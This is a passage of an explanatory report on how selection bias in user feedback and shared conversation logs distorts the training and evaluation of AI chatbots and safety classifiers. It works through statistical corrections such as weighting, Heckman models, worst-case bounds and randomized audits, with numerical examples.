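Providers face a similar difficulty with suggestions that programmers can accept or ignore. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on the acceptance rate could favour many short, simple suggestions, so GitHub now also counts how much suggested code stays in the final file. Cursor trained an earlier model, Tab, on which suggestions people accepted, using data from a service that handled over 400 million requests a day. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both changes are relative, programmers accepted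 about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). They saw fewer bad suggestions, but Cursor can't observe whether they would have accepted the ones Tab no longer made.

### Users who leave take their feedback with them

A model that serves some people badly may collect less data from them, and the next version may then serve them even worse because it learns from the people who stayed. Sheng and colleagues describe the first step with the example of a chatbot that drives away an ethnic group.

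Meta's data are consistent with the first step. New users whose share of thumbs-down ratings was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 7% lower odds of being active a week later. Han and colleagues adjusted for how much people used the chatbot that day, but the result still doesn't prove that bad answers caused them to leave.

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 hobbyists and 1,000 patients. Each month 90% of the hobbyists and 70% of the patients are satisfied, everyone else leaves, and 100 new people join each group. The number of hobbyists stays at 1,000, because 100 leave and 100 arrive. The number of patients falls to about 333, at which point departures equal arrivals. Average satisfaction rises from 80% to 85% even though the model hasn't changed.

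New patients keep arriving, so this loop does not remove patients altogether. But patient numbers would keep falling if the chatbot's reputation put off newcomers or if each new version served them worse.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, study a related loop in which a model's outputs enter its later training data. In their example, two-thirds of the health workers photographed in a dataset are nurses and one-third are doctors, but the photographs don't show which is which. A model that always makes the most likely guess labels every new photograph "nurse". If people post those labels online and the next model trains on them, the share of photographs labeled "nurse" grows with each round. A model that labels a random two-thirds as nurses keeps the share steady.

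Suppose each round adds m new examples from people and k from the model, and training adds at most δ to whatever bias is already in the data. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the total added bias never exceeds:

δ × (m + k) / m

If δ is half a percentage point and people supply half of the new examples, the bias can grow by at most one point, however many rounds there are. If people supply only a tenth, the limit is five points.

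This guarantee assumes that the mix of inputs stays fixed. It wouldn't cover a chatbot that loses its patients, because the new human examples would become less representative. A provider would need new data that doesn't depend on who is happy with the current model, such as conversations with people it recruits at random.

Users can also stop contributing data while they keep using the service. The code editor Zed stores a conversation only if the user rates a response, so it stores no new conversations from a programmer who gets tired of rating bad answers and stops.

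Some training methods leave out users who stop replying. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train models on users' follow-up messages. If someone asks for a yes or no, gets a sentence and complains, the method compares the probability the model assigns to each word of its answer with and without the complaint as input. It then lowers the probability of the words that the complaint made less likely. The researchers started with about 20,000 conversations from the WildChat logs and discarded around 6,000 that ended after one answer. Presumably, some of those users had got what they wanted and others had given up.

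The training still raised one model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, from 37.9 to 46.1, although the model did slightly worse on difficult maths and coding prompts. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also reports gains from WildChat conversations. But these tests don't measure whether a model improves for the people who left.

### A classifier that looks accurate

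Selection can also mislead a provider about its safety tools. Suppose a provider tests a classifier that flags dangerous conversations, using only contributors' conversations, and finds that it wrongly flags 0.5% of them. About 70% of the provider's traffic resembles this test data. The other 30% comes from people such as nurses and crime novelists, whose harmless conversations often look dangerous, and the classifier wrongly flags 4% of their conversations.

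| Type of traffic | Share of all traffic | Wrongly flagged | Wrong flags per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the contributors' | 70% | 0.5% | 3,500 |
| Everything else | 30% | 4% | 12,000 |
| Total | 100% | 1.55% | 15,500 |

The true error rate is 1.55%, about three times what the provider measured. The provider expected 5,000 wrong flags per million conversations but gets 15,500, and 77% of them affect people who were missing from its test. If it hired only enough reviewers for 5,000, they will fall behind. If the classifier blocks conversations automatically, it may drive some of the nurses away, leaving even fewer of them in the next test.

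The provider might also make the classifier stricter because it believes the rate of wrong flags is still below its limit. If the limit were 1%, the provider would think it could allow twice as many wrong flags, when the classifier had already exceeded the limit.

Missing data can also hide dangerous conversations and make a safety classifier look more accurate than it is. Suppose that in every million conversations, 800 people ask for help with scams and 200 try to forge prescriptions. The classifier catches 95% of the scams but only 20% of the forgeries, because its training data had no examples of forgery. If contributors' data include scams but no forgeries, the provider measures a detection rate of 95%. The true rate across both kinds of request is (760 + 40) / 1,000, or 80%.

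If the provider found no forgeries in a million conversations from contributors, a standard calculation would put the rate below about 3 per million with 95% confidence. That bound would be correct for contributors, but the rate across all the provider's traffic would be more than 60 times the bound.

Providers are more likely to discover that a classifier wrongly flagged a request than that it missed a forgery. A nurse whose question gets blocked can complain, while someone who has just forged a prescription has no reason to. Monitoring unshared traffic for abuse wouldn't necessarily help, because the provider may use the same classifier to do it.

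### The experiment that would measure the effect

No published study appears to have trained the same model separately on data from customers who took a discount and customers who refused it. Researchers could do this by training two identical copies of a model in the same way, each on the same number of conversations from a different group. They would then test both copies on new conversations from both groups, ask members of each group to judge the answers, and count wrongful refusals and missed misuse separately.

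If the copies performed equally well for everyone, selection would matter little for training, even if it still distorted measured failure rates. If the copy trained on discounted customers' data did worse only for customers who had refused the discount, the difference would measure how much leaving out their data hurt the model's performance for them. If it did worse for both groups, the discount might have attracted junk prompts or careless ratings. The researchers would need to repeat the training several times, since two copies can differ by chance.

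The hardest part would be getting conversations from customers who had refused to share them. Larger payments would persuade only some of these customers. A provider could also pay them to judge answers to invented prompts. This would show whether their preferences differ from contributors' without exposing their conversations, but it wouldn't show what they normally ask.

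## Detecting and correcting the bias

Nobody appears to have run that experiment, so a provider has to adjust its existing data to account for the missing customers. Statisticians have several ways to do this, all of which rely on an assumption about those customers.

### Weighting the contributors

The provider with 1,000 projects had a true failure rate of 2.2%. Its small discount attracted 280 low-sensitivity projects and 15 high-sensitivity ones, and their data gave a rate of 1.20%. With inverse-probability weighting, each low-sensitivity contributor, which had a 40% chance of sharing, counts as 1/0.40, or 2.5 projects. Each high-sensitivity one, which had a 5% chance, counts as 1/0.05, or 20. The weighted failure rate is:

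(280 × 2.5 × 1% + 15 × 20 × 5%) / (280 × 2.5 + 15 × 20) = 2.2%

Post-stratification reaches the same figure by estimating the failure rate within each group and averaging those rates in proportion to each group's size in the population: 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.2%. The provider must know those sizes. Weighting instead requires each contributor's chance of sharing data, which the provider can estimate from several characteristics at once, such as spending, country and choice of model.

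With either method, the provider has to sort the projects that refused into groups without reading their conversations. It knows what they spend, but it may not know which give medical advice unless it asks when they sign up.

Weighting also makes the estimate less stable, because 15 projects stand in for 300. If one of the 15 failed 20% of the time instead of 5%, the estimate would rise from 2.2% to 2.5%. By Kish's formula, the 295 weighted projects are about as informative as 129 equally weighted ones.

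Selection within a group is a more serious problem. Suppose the high-sensitivity projects whose owners share data fail only 2% of the time, because owners with worse products kept theirs private, while the group as a whole still fails 5% of the time. The raw rate is now 1.05%, and weighting raises it only to 1.3%. The provider would see nothing wrong in its data, and it might trust the 1.3% figure more because it had applied a correction.

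### A correction for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Andrea Morandi and Mahesh Viswanathan of Cisco try to correct selection within groups. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored four AI answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. Of the 20,000 answers to the 5,000 prompts they took, 62.5% scored 7 or more out of 10, which they counted as good.

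The researchers then hid the scores and simulated users who rated only some of the answers. Depending on the topic, between 2% and 12% of satisfied users left a rating. Dissatisfied users were more likely to leave one, up to 10 times as likely in the main test. All the ratings were honest, but only 26% were positive.

The correction has three steps:

1. Software groups prompts with similar meanings into topics. It found 18 topics and discarded about 49% of the answers because their prompts didn't clearly belong to any of them.
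2. A two-stage Bayesian model, which starts from stated assumptions called priors and updates them with data, estimates how often users in each topic leave a rating and how often those ratings are positive. If a topic has few ratings, the model pulls its estimates towards the average for all topics.
3. The program averages the topics by their share of all conversations instead of their share of ratings, which is post-stratification.

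The basic version of this method estimated that 36% of the answers were good, which was still 26 percentage points too low. Within each topic, dissatisfied users rated more often, and balancing the topics couldn't correct for that.

Morandi and Viswanathan also tested a version with separate response rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users. For its priors, they assumed that about 7% of satisfied users leave a rating and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to leave one. This version estimated that 55% of the answers were good, with a 95% range of 38% to 72%. In 50 repetitions with new simulated ratings, the range included the true figure every time.

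The table shows how far each method missed the true figure, in percentage points, as the simulated bias increased:

| Most that dissatisfied users could outrespond satisfied ones | Raw average | Inverse-probability weighting by topic | Model with priors about response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 times | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 times | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 times | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

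The paper's abstract reports an error of 25 to 43 points for the raw average, but the detailed results include errors as low as 2.5 points. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the model with priors did worse than the raw average because it corrected for a bias that wasn't there. The four models without these priors were off by 22 to 33 points at the 10-times setting.

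### Why the ratings alone can't give the answer

Suppose users ask 1,000 questions on one topic and leave 40 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down. Very different levels of quality could produce those ratings:

| Good answers | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10% | 10% | 40 | 60 |
| 500 | 8% | 12% | 40 | 60 |
| 800 | 5% | 30% | 40 | 60 |

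If q is the share of good answers, and r₁ and r₂ are the chances that satisfied and dissatisfied users leave a rating, then:

thumbs up = 1,000 × q × r₁

thumbs down = 1,000 × (1 − q) × r₂

These are two equations with three unknowns, so many combinations of values fit equally well. More ratings in the same proportions wouldn't narrow the choice. A prior about r₁ and r₂ supplies the missing information, and the result depends on that prior. Morandi and Viswanathan cite industry surveys in which negative feedback is between 1.5 and 6 times as common as positive feedback. In this example, half the answers are good if dissatisfied users are 1.5 times as likely to rate as satisfied users, and 80% are good if they are 6 times as likely.

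A provider also can't choose between corrections by checking which best predicts the ratings, because the basic model predicted them about as well as the model with priors.

The priors suited the simulation well, since the assumed response rate of 7% for satisfied users is exactly the midpoint of the range that Morandi and Viswanathan had programmed. They suggest that a real company, which knows how many thumbs up it gets per conversation but not how many users were satisfied, estimate the response rate by assuming that about half its answers are good. In the example, this would make dissatisfied users 60/40, or 1.5, times as likely to rate as satisfied users, and correcting for that difference gives back the assumption that half the answers are good. For a single topic, the method returns 50% whatever the ratings are. The experiment used fixed priors instead of this method, so it is evidence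 that knowing people's rating habits helps, but a company would still need another way to learn them.

The users in this experiment were simulated, and GPT-4's scores were used in place of human judgement. The paper also cites *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025) for the case of a real AI service whose quality was estimated at 34% from raw feedback and 83% after correction. This case isn't independent confirmation, because Morandi worked on both publications and the 83% is itself a corrected estimate.

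A simpler check for ratings is to pay people to judge a random sample of the unrated conversations, if the company already holds them and has permission to read them. With a sample of 400, the company could estimate the share of good answers to within about 5 percentage points, compared with about 17 for the model with priors. This doesn't work for customers who refused to share their logs, because the company has none of their conversations to sample.

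### Bounds that assume nothing about refusers

A provider can also calculate the lowest and highest failure rates consistent with its data. In the 1,000-project example, 29.5% of projects share and have a failure rate of 1.20%. If the others never fail, the overall rate is 0.295 × 1.20%, or about 0.4%. If they always fail, it is about 71%. These worst-case bounds must contain the true rate of 2.2%, but they are too wide to be useful. If the provider can show that no group of projects fails more than 10% of the time, the upper bound drops to 7.4%.

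*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) recommends that pollsters include this kind of uncertainty in their published margins. For a yes-or-no question, its total margin of error is:

½ × √(p² / N + (1 − p)²)

Here p is the share of people who respond and N is the number of responses. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second depends only on the share of people who don't respond. With 29.5% participation and 2.95 million logs, the margin is about 35 percentage points, whereas the conventional margin for those logs was 0.01.

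### Estimating what refusers would have shown

Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, proposed a way to get a single estimate instead of a range. His method models both the decision to take part and the outcome, and allows the unobserved influences on each to be correlated. In the simplest case, it assumes that these influences follow a bell curve, which gives:

average among participants = true average + c × λ

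The number c measures how strongly participation is related to the outcome. The value of λ depends only on the share of people who take part. It is large when few do and falls to zero when everyone does.

If the provider randomly offers some owners a small discount and others a larger one, it gets two equations with two unknowns. At the small discount, 29.5% of owners share data, λ is 1.17, and the measured failure rate is 1.20%. If both groups respond to the larger discount, 68% share data, λ is 0.53, and the measured rate is 1.71%. Solving the equations gives an estimated average failure rate of 2.1%, close to the true 2.2%.

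But if only low-sensitivity projects respond to the larger discount, then 57.5% of owners share, λ is 0.68, and the measured rate is 1.10%. The same calculation gives slightly less than 1%, which is further from the true rate than either raw figure. The method assumes that the trend among people who respond to money continues among those who don't. Here, the owners who joined for the extra money had safer projects, while most of the remaining owners had promised confidentiality and had riskier ones.

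### A survey with a known answer

Researchers have tested these methods on a survey for which they knew the true answers. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) examines a survey that Norway's statistics agency sent to a random sample of adults after the country's first COVID-19 lockdown. The agency chose at random whether to offer each person no payment, a low payment or a high one. It also had government records of employment and earnings for everyone in the sample, including those who didn't respond.

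The high payment raised participation from 45.7% to 51.6% but made the results less accurate. Before the lockdown, 57% of the population had a job. The employment rate was about 6 percentage points higher than that among participants who were offered nothing, and about 11 points higher among those offered the high payment.

The problem was visible in the survey answers even without the government records. In the unpaid group, 7.5% of participants had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% in the high-payment group.

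The corrections did poorly:

| Method | Estimated employment before the lockdown (true figure 57%) |
|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | 30% to 83% |
| Worst-case bounds using the random payments | 34% to 83% |
| Straight-line estimate from the random payments | 77% |
| Heckman's selection model | 83% |

Because payments were assigned at random, every payment group has the same true average, which must lie within every group's range. Combining the ranges therefore narrows the bounds, but the effect was small because so many people in each group were missing.

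Weighting by age, gender, immigration status and schooling sometimes made the results less accurate. In the high-payment group, it increased the error in the estimated rate of job loss from 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points. People with the same background could evidently differ in ways that affected both their work and their willingness to answer.

Dutz and colleagues argue that some nonrespondents had seen the invitation and declined, while others had never noticed it. People who joined for money were more likely to have had jobs, but those who joined after a reminder email were less likely to. When the researchers modelled both kinds of nonrespondent, their estimates were narrower and closer to the truth.

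Data owners may have different reasons for not sharing data with an AI provider. A hobbyist may never have opened the settings page, while a hospital's lawyers may have read the terms and refused. A provider could randomise both its reminder emails and its discounts to see how those who overlooked the option differ from those who refused it. The hospital would probably ignore both, so its data would still be missing.

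A provider that hasn't randomised anything might try the method in *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024), which uses people who responded only after follow-up to estimate the answers of those who never responded. The Norwegian results are a reason for caution, since money and reminders brought in different people.

### Offers that reach more of the missing customers

Random discounts help detect selection, but the provider has to accept complaints about unequal prices and run the experiment long enough to collect failures from projects that joined only for the higher discount. In Norway, researchers estimated that 102% of the people who joined for the high payment were employed, which is impossible. The estimate was imprecise because the extra money had brought in relatively few people. A provider could get equally strange results if a larger discount attracted only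 a handful of medical firms.

The provider could instead pay more to groups that rarely share. Suppose, as in the earlier example of buying data, that owners of low-sensitivity projects would accept $100 a month and owners of high-sensitivity ones $400. Paying these rates to 700 low-sensitivity and 300 high-sensitivity projects would cost $190,000 a month, compared with $400,000 if everyone received $400. But some owners would describe a film chatbot as a medical product to get the extra $300. Medical firms that joined might also be safer than those that still refused.

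A company that asks fewer customers for data can afford to pay each of them more. Lin simulated a company that used personal data to price smartwatches. If the company asked all its customers, each extra fact about a person would be worth 27 cents to it, which is less than most people would accept for most facts. If it trained its pricing model on data from a random 1% of customers, it could pay up to $16.65 per fact. That is more than three times the price at which 97.5% of people would share even the most expensive fact. The calculation assumes that 1% of customers is enough to train the model well.

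Lin also suggests collecting such data from a separate panel, so that people needn't worry about how their answers will affect the prices they pay. An AI provider could recruit nurses and pay them to ask its model realistic questions. It could choose the mix of people in advance, but nurses cost more per hour than the ordinary survey participants in the HUMAINE study. The nurses would also know that no patient was waiting for the answer. The panel might show that the model gives wrong doses, but not how often patients ask about doses or what they do next.

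To measure failures in real use, the provider could audit a small random sample of all its traffic, including projects that turned down the discount. With a sample of 2,000 conversations and the true failure rate of 2.2%, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. The provider would need permission from the customer and probably from the user. It should ask before the conversation starts, because people may refuse after seeing an embarrassing answer. If a fifth of those asked refused, and their failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, the refusals alone would add 2 percentage points of uncertainty.

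Customers with zero data retention might agree to conduct an audit themselves. A hospital's staff, for example, could check a random sample and send the provider only the number of failures. This would take staff time, and a hospital worried about lawsuits might be lenient in what it counted as a failure. The provider would also have no examples to learn from.

An automated count could cover far more conversations. Suppose software checks each conversation for a failure and then reports the correct result with a probability of 75% and the opposite result with a probability of 25%. Nobody could tell from a single report whether that conversation had gone wrong. But if the true failure rate is 2.2%, the share of reported failures should be:

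0.75 × 2.2% + 0.25 × 97.8% = 26.1%

The provider can reverse the calculation by subtracting 25 percentage points and doubling the remainder. The deliberate errors leave a margin of error of about 0.17 percentage points with a million conversations and about 1.7 points with 10,000. The larger margin is nearly as large as the failure rate itself, so the method works better for large services than for small groups of customers.

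This count would still miss any failure that the software didn't recognise. Customers with zero data retention might accept the count, since the provider would keep none of their prompts, but they would have to let the software read each conversation as it happened. As with the hospital's own audit, the provider couldn't use the totals to train a model to give better answers.

### Whether payment spoils the data

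Payment can affect who contributes, and Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* that it can also weaken people's own reasons for contributing. They describe a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already liked drawing. Once the rewards stopped, children who had been promised one drew less in their free time than children who had received no reward or an unexpected one. The children promised a reward also produced slightly worse drawings.

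Santy and colleagues argue that people who are paid for a task begin to see the money as their reason for doing it. They look for shortcuts, such as having an AI model write their answers. The company responds with closer supervision and higher pay, which makes the work feel even less voluntary. The researchers contrast this with Wikipedia and Reddit, where people contribute without payment because they care about the subject or the community.

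This is a position paper with no new experiments. Its argument also applies more to paid ratings than to discounts for shared logs. Santy and colleagues praise products that collect data while people use them for something else, such as robot vacuums that map a home as they clean. A programmer who shares sessions for a discount still wants working code, so the discount gives them little reason to write careless prompts. Free tokens might still encourage some people to generate junk.

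Relying on intrinsic motivation doesn't remove selection bias either. Santy and colleagues acknowledge that rewards such as satisfying curiosity or competing with others appeal to some groups more than others. Arena's voters, for example, receive no money but are unusually fond of puzzles.

Evidence from reviews suggests that payment can make opinions more representative. Airbnb's coupon drew reviews from guests whose stays had been mediocre, and Glassdoor's access rule produced fewer extreme ratings. These results can fit the crowding-out argument, because people who rate for a reward may have more typical opinions and still take less care.

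Suppose 80% of a chatbot's users are satisfied. Unpaid volunteers rate carefully, but dissatisfied users are three times as likely to volunteer, so only 57% of the ratings are positive. If the provider pays users to rate, everyone does, but 10% click at random, so 77% of the ratings are positive. The paid ratings are much better for measuring satisfaction, despite the random clicks. To train a model, however, the provider might prefer fewer ratings from people who had read the answers closely, especially when the answers are about medicines.

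Payment doesn't always attract typical people, as the Norwegian survey showed. A provider could test how payment affects who takes part and how carefully they rate by paying a random half of its raters and including some answers it already knows to be wrong. If the paid raters caught fewer of these errors, they were probably taking less care. Santy and colleagues suggest giving contributors an unannounced reward afterwards, to preserve their interest in the task. That would probably stop working once people learned to expect the reward.

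### What to publish with a feedback dataset

Outsiders can't check any of these corrections without knowing how the provider collected its data. A short statement would let them repeat the main calculations. For the provider with 1,000 eligible projects, it might contain the following invented details:

| Information | Example | How a reader could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Who was eligible | 1,000 of 1,250 projects; the other 250 had zero data retention | To see that weighting can't cover a fifth of the projects |
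| Acceptance rate by group | 40% of low-sensitivity projects and 5% of high-sensitivity ones | To calculate weights and worst-case bounds |
| Payment | $100 a month from January to June, then $200 | To separate changes in the model from changes in who contributed |
| What the provider excluded | Conversations containing health records, which were 3% of shared traffic | To judge which failures the data can't reveal |

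The provider should report acceptance rates as a share of traffic as well as of customers. If 40% of customers accept but share only their least important projects, the data may cover 5% of their use of the model. The provider should also report how many customers joined and later left, since the insurance study found that drivers who dropped out differed from those who stayed.

A provider could publish acceptance rates for each group of customers, even groups in which nearly everyone refused, because calculating them doesn't require anyone to read a conversation. But the provider may not want competitors to know how many hospitals it serves, and figures for a group with only two members could reveal what each of them decided. It could combine small groups and round the figures in the public statement, and give the full figures to an outside auditor.
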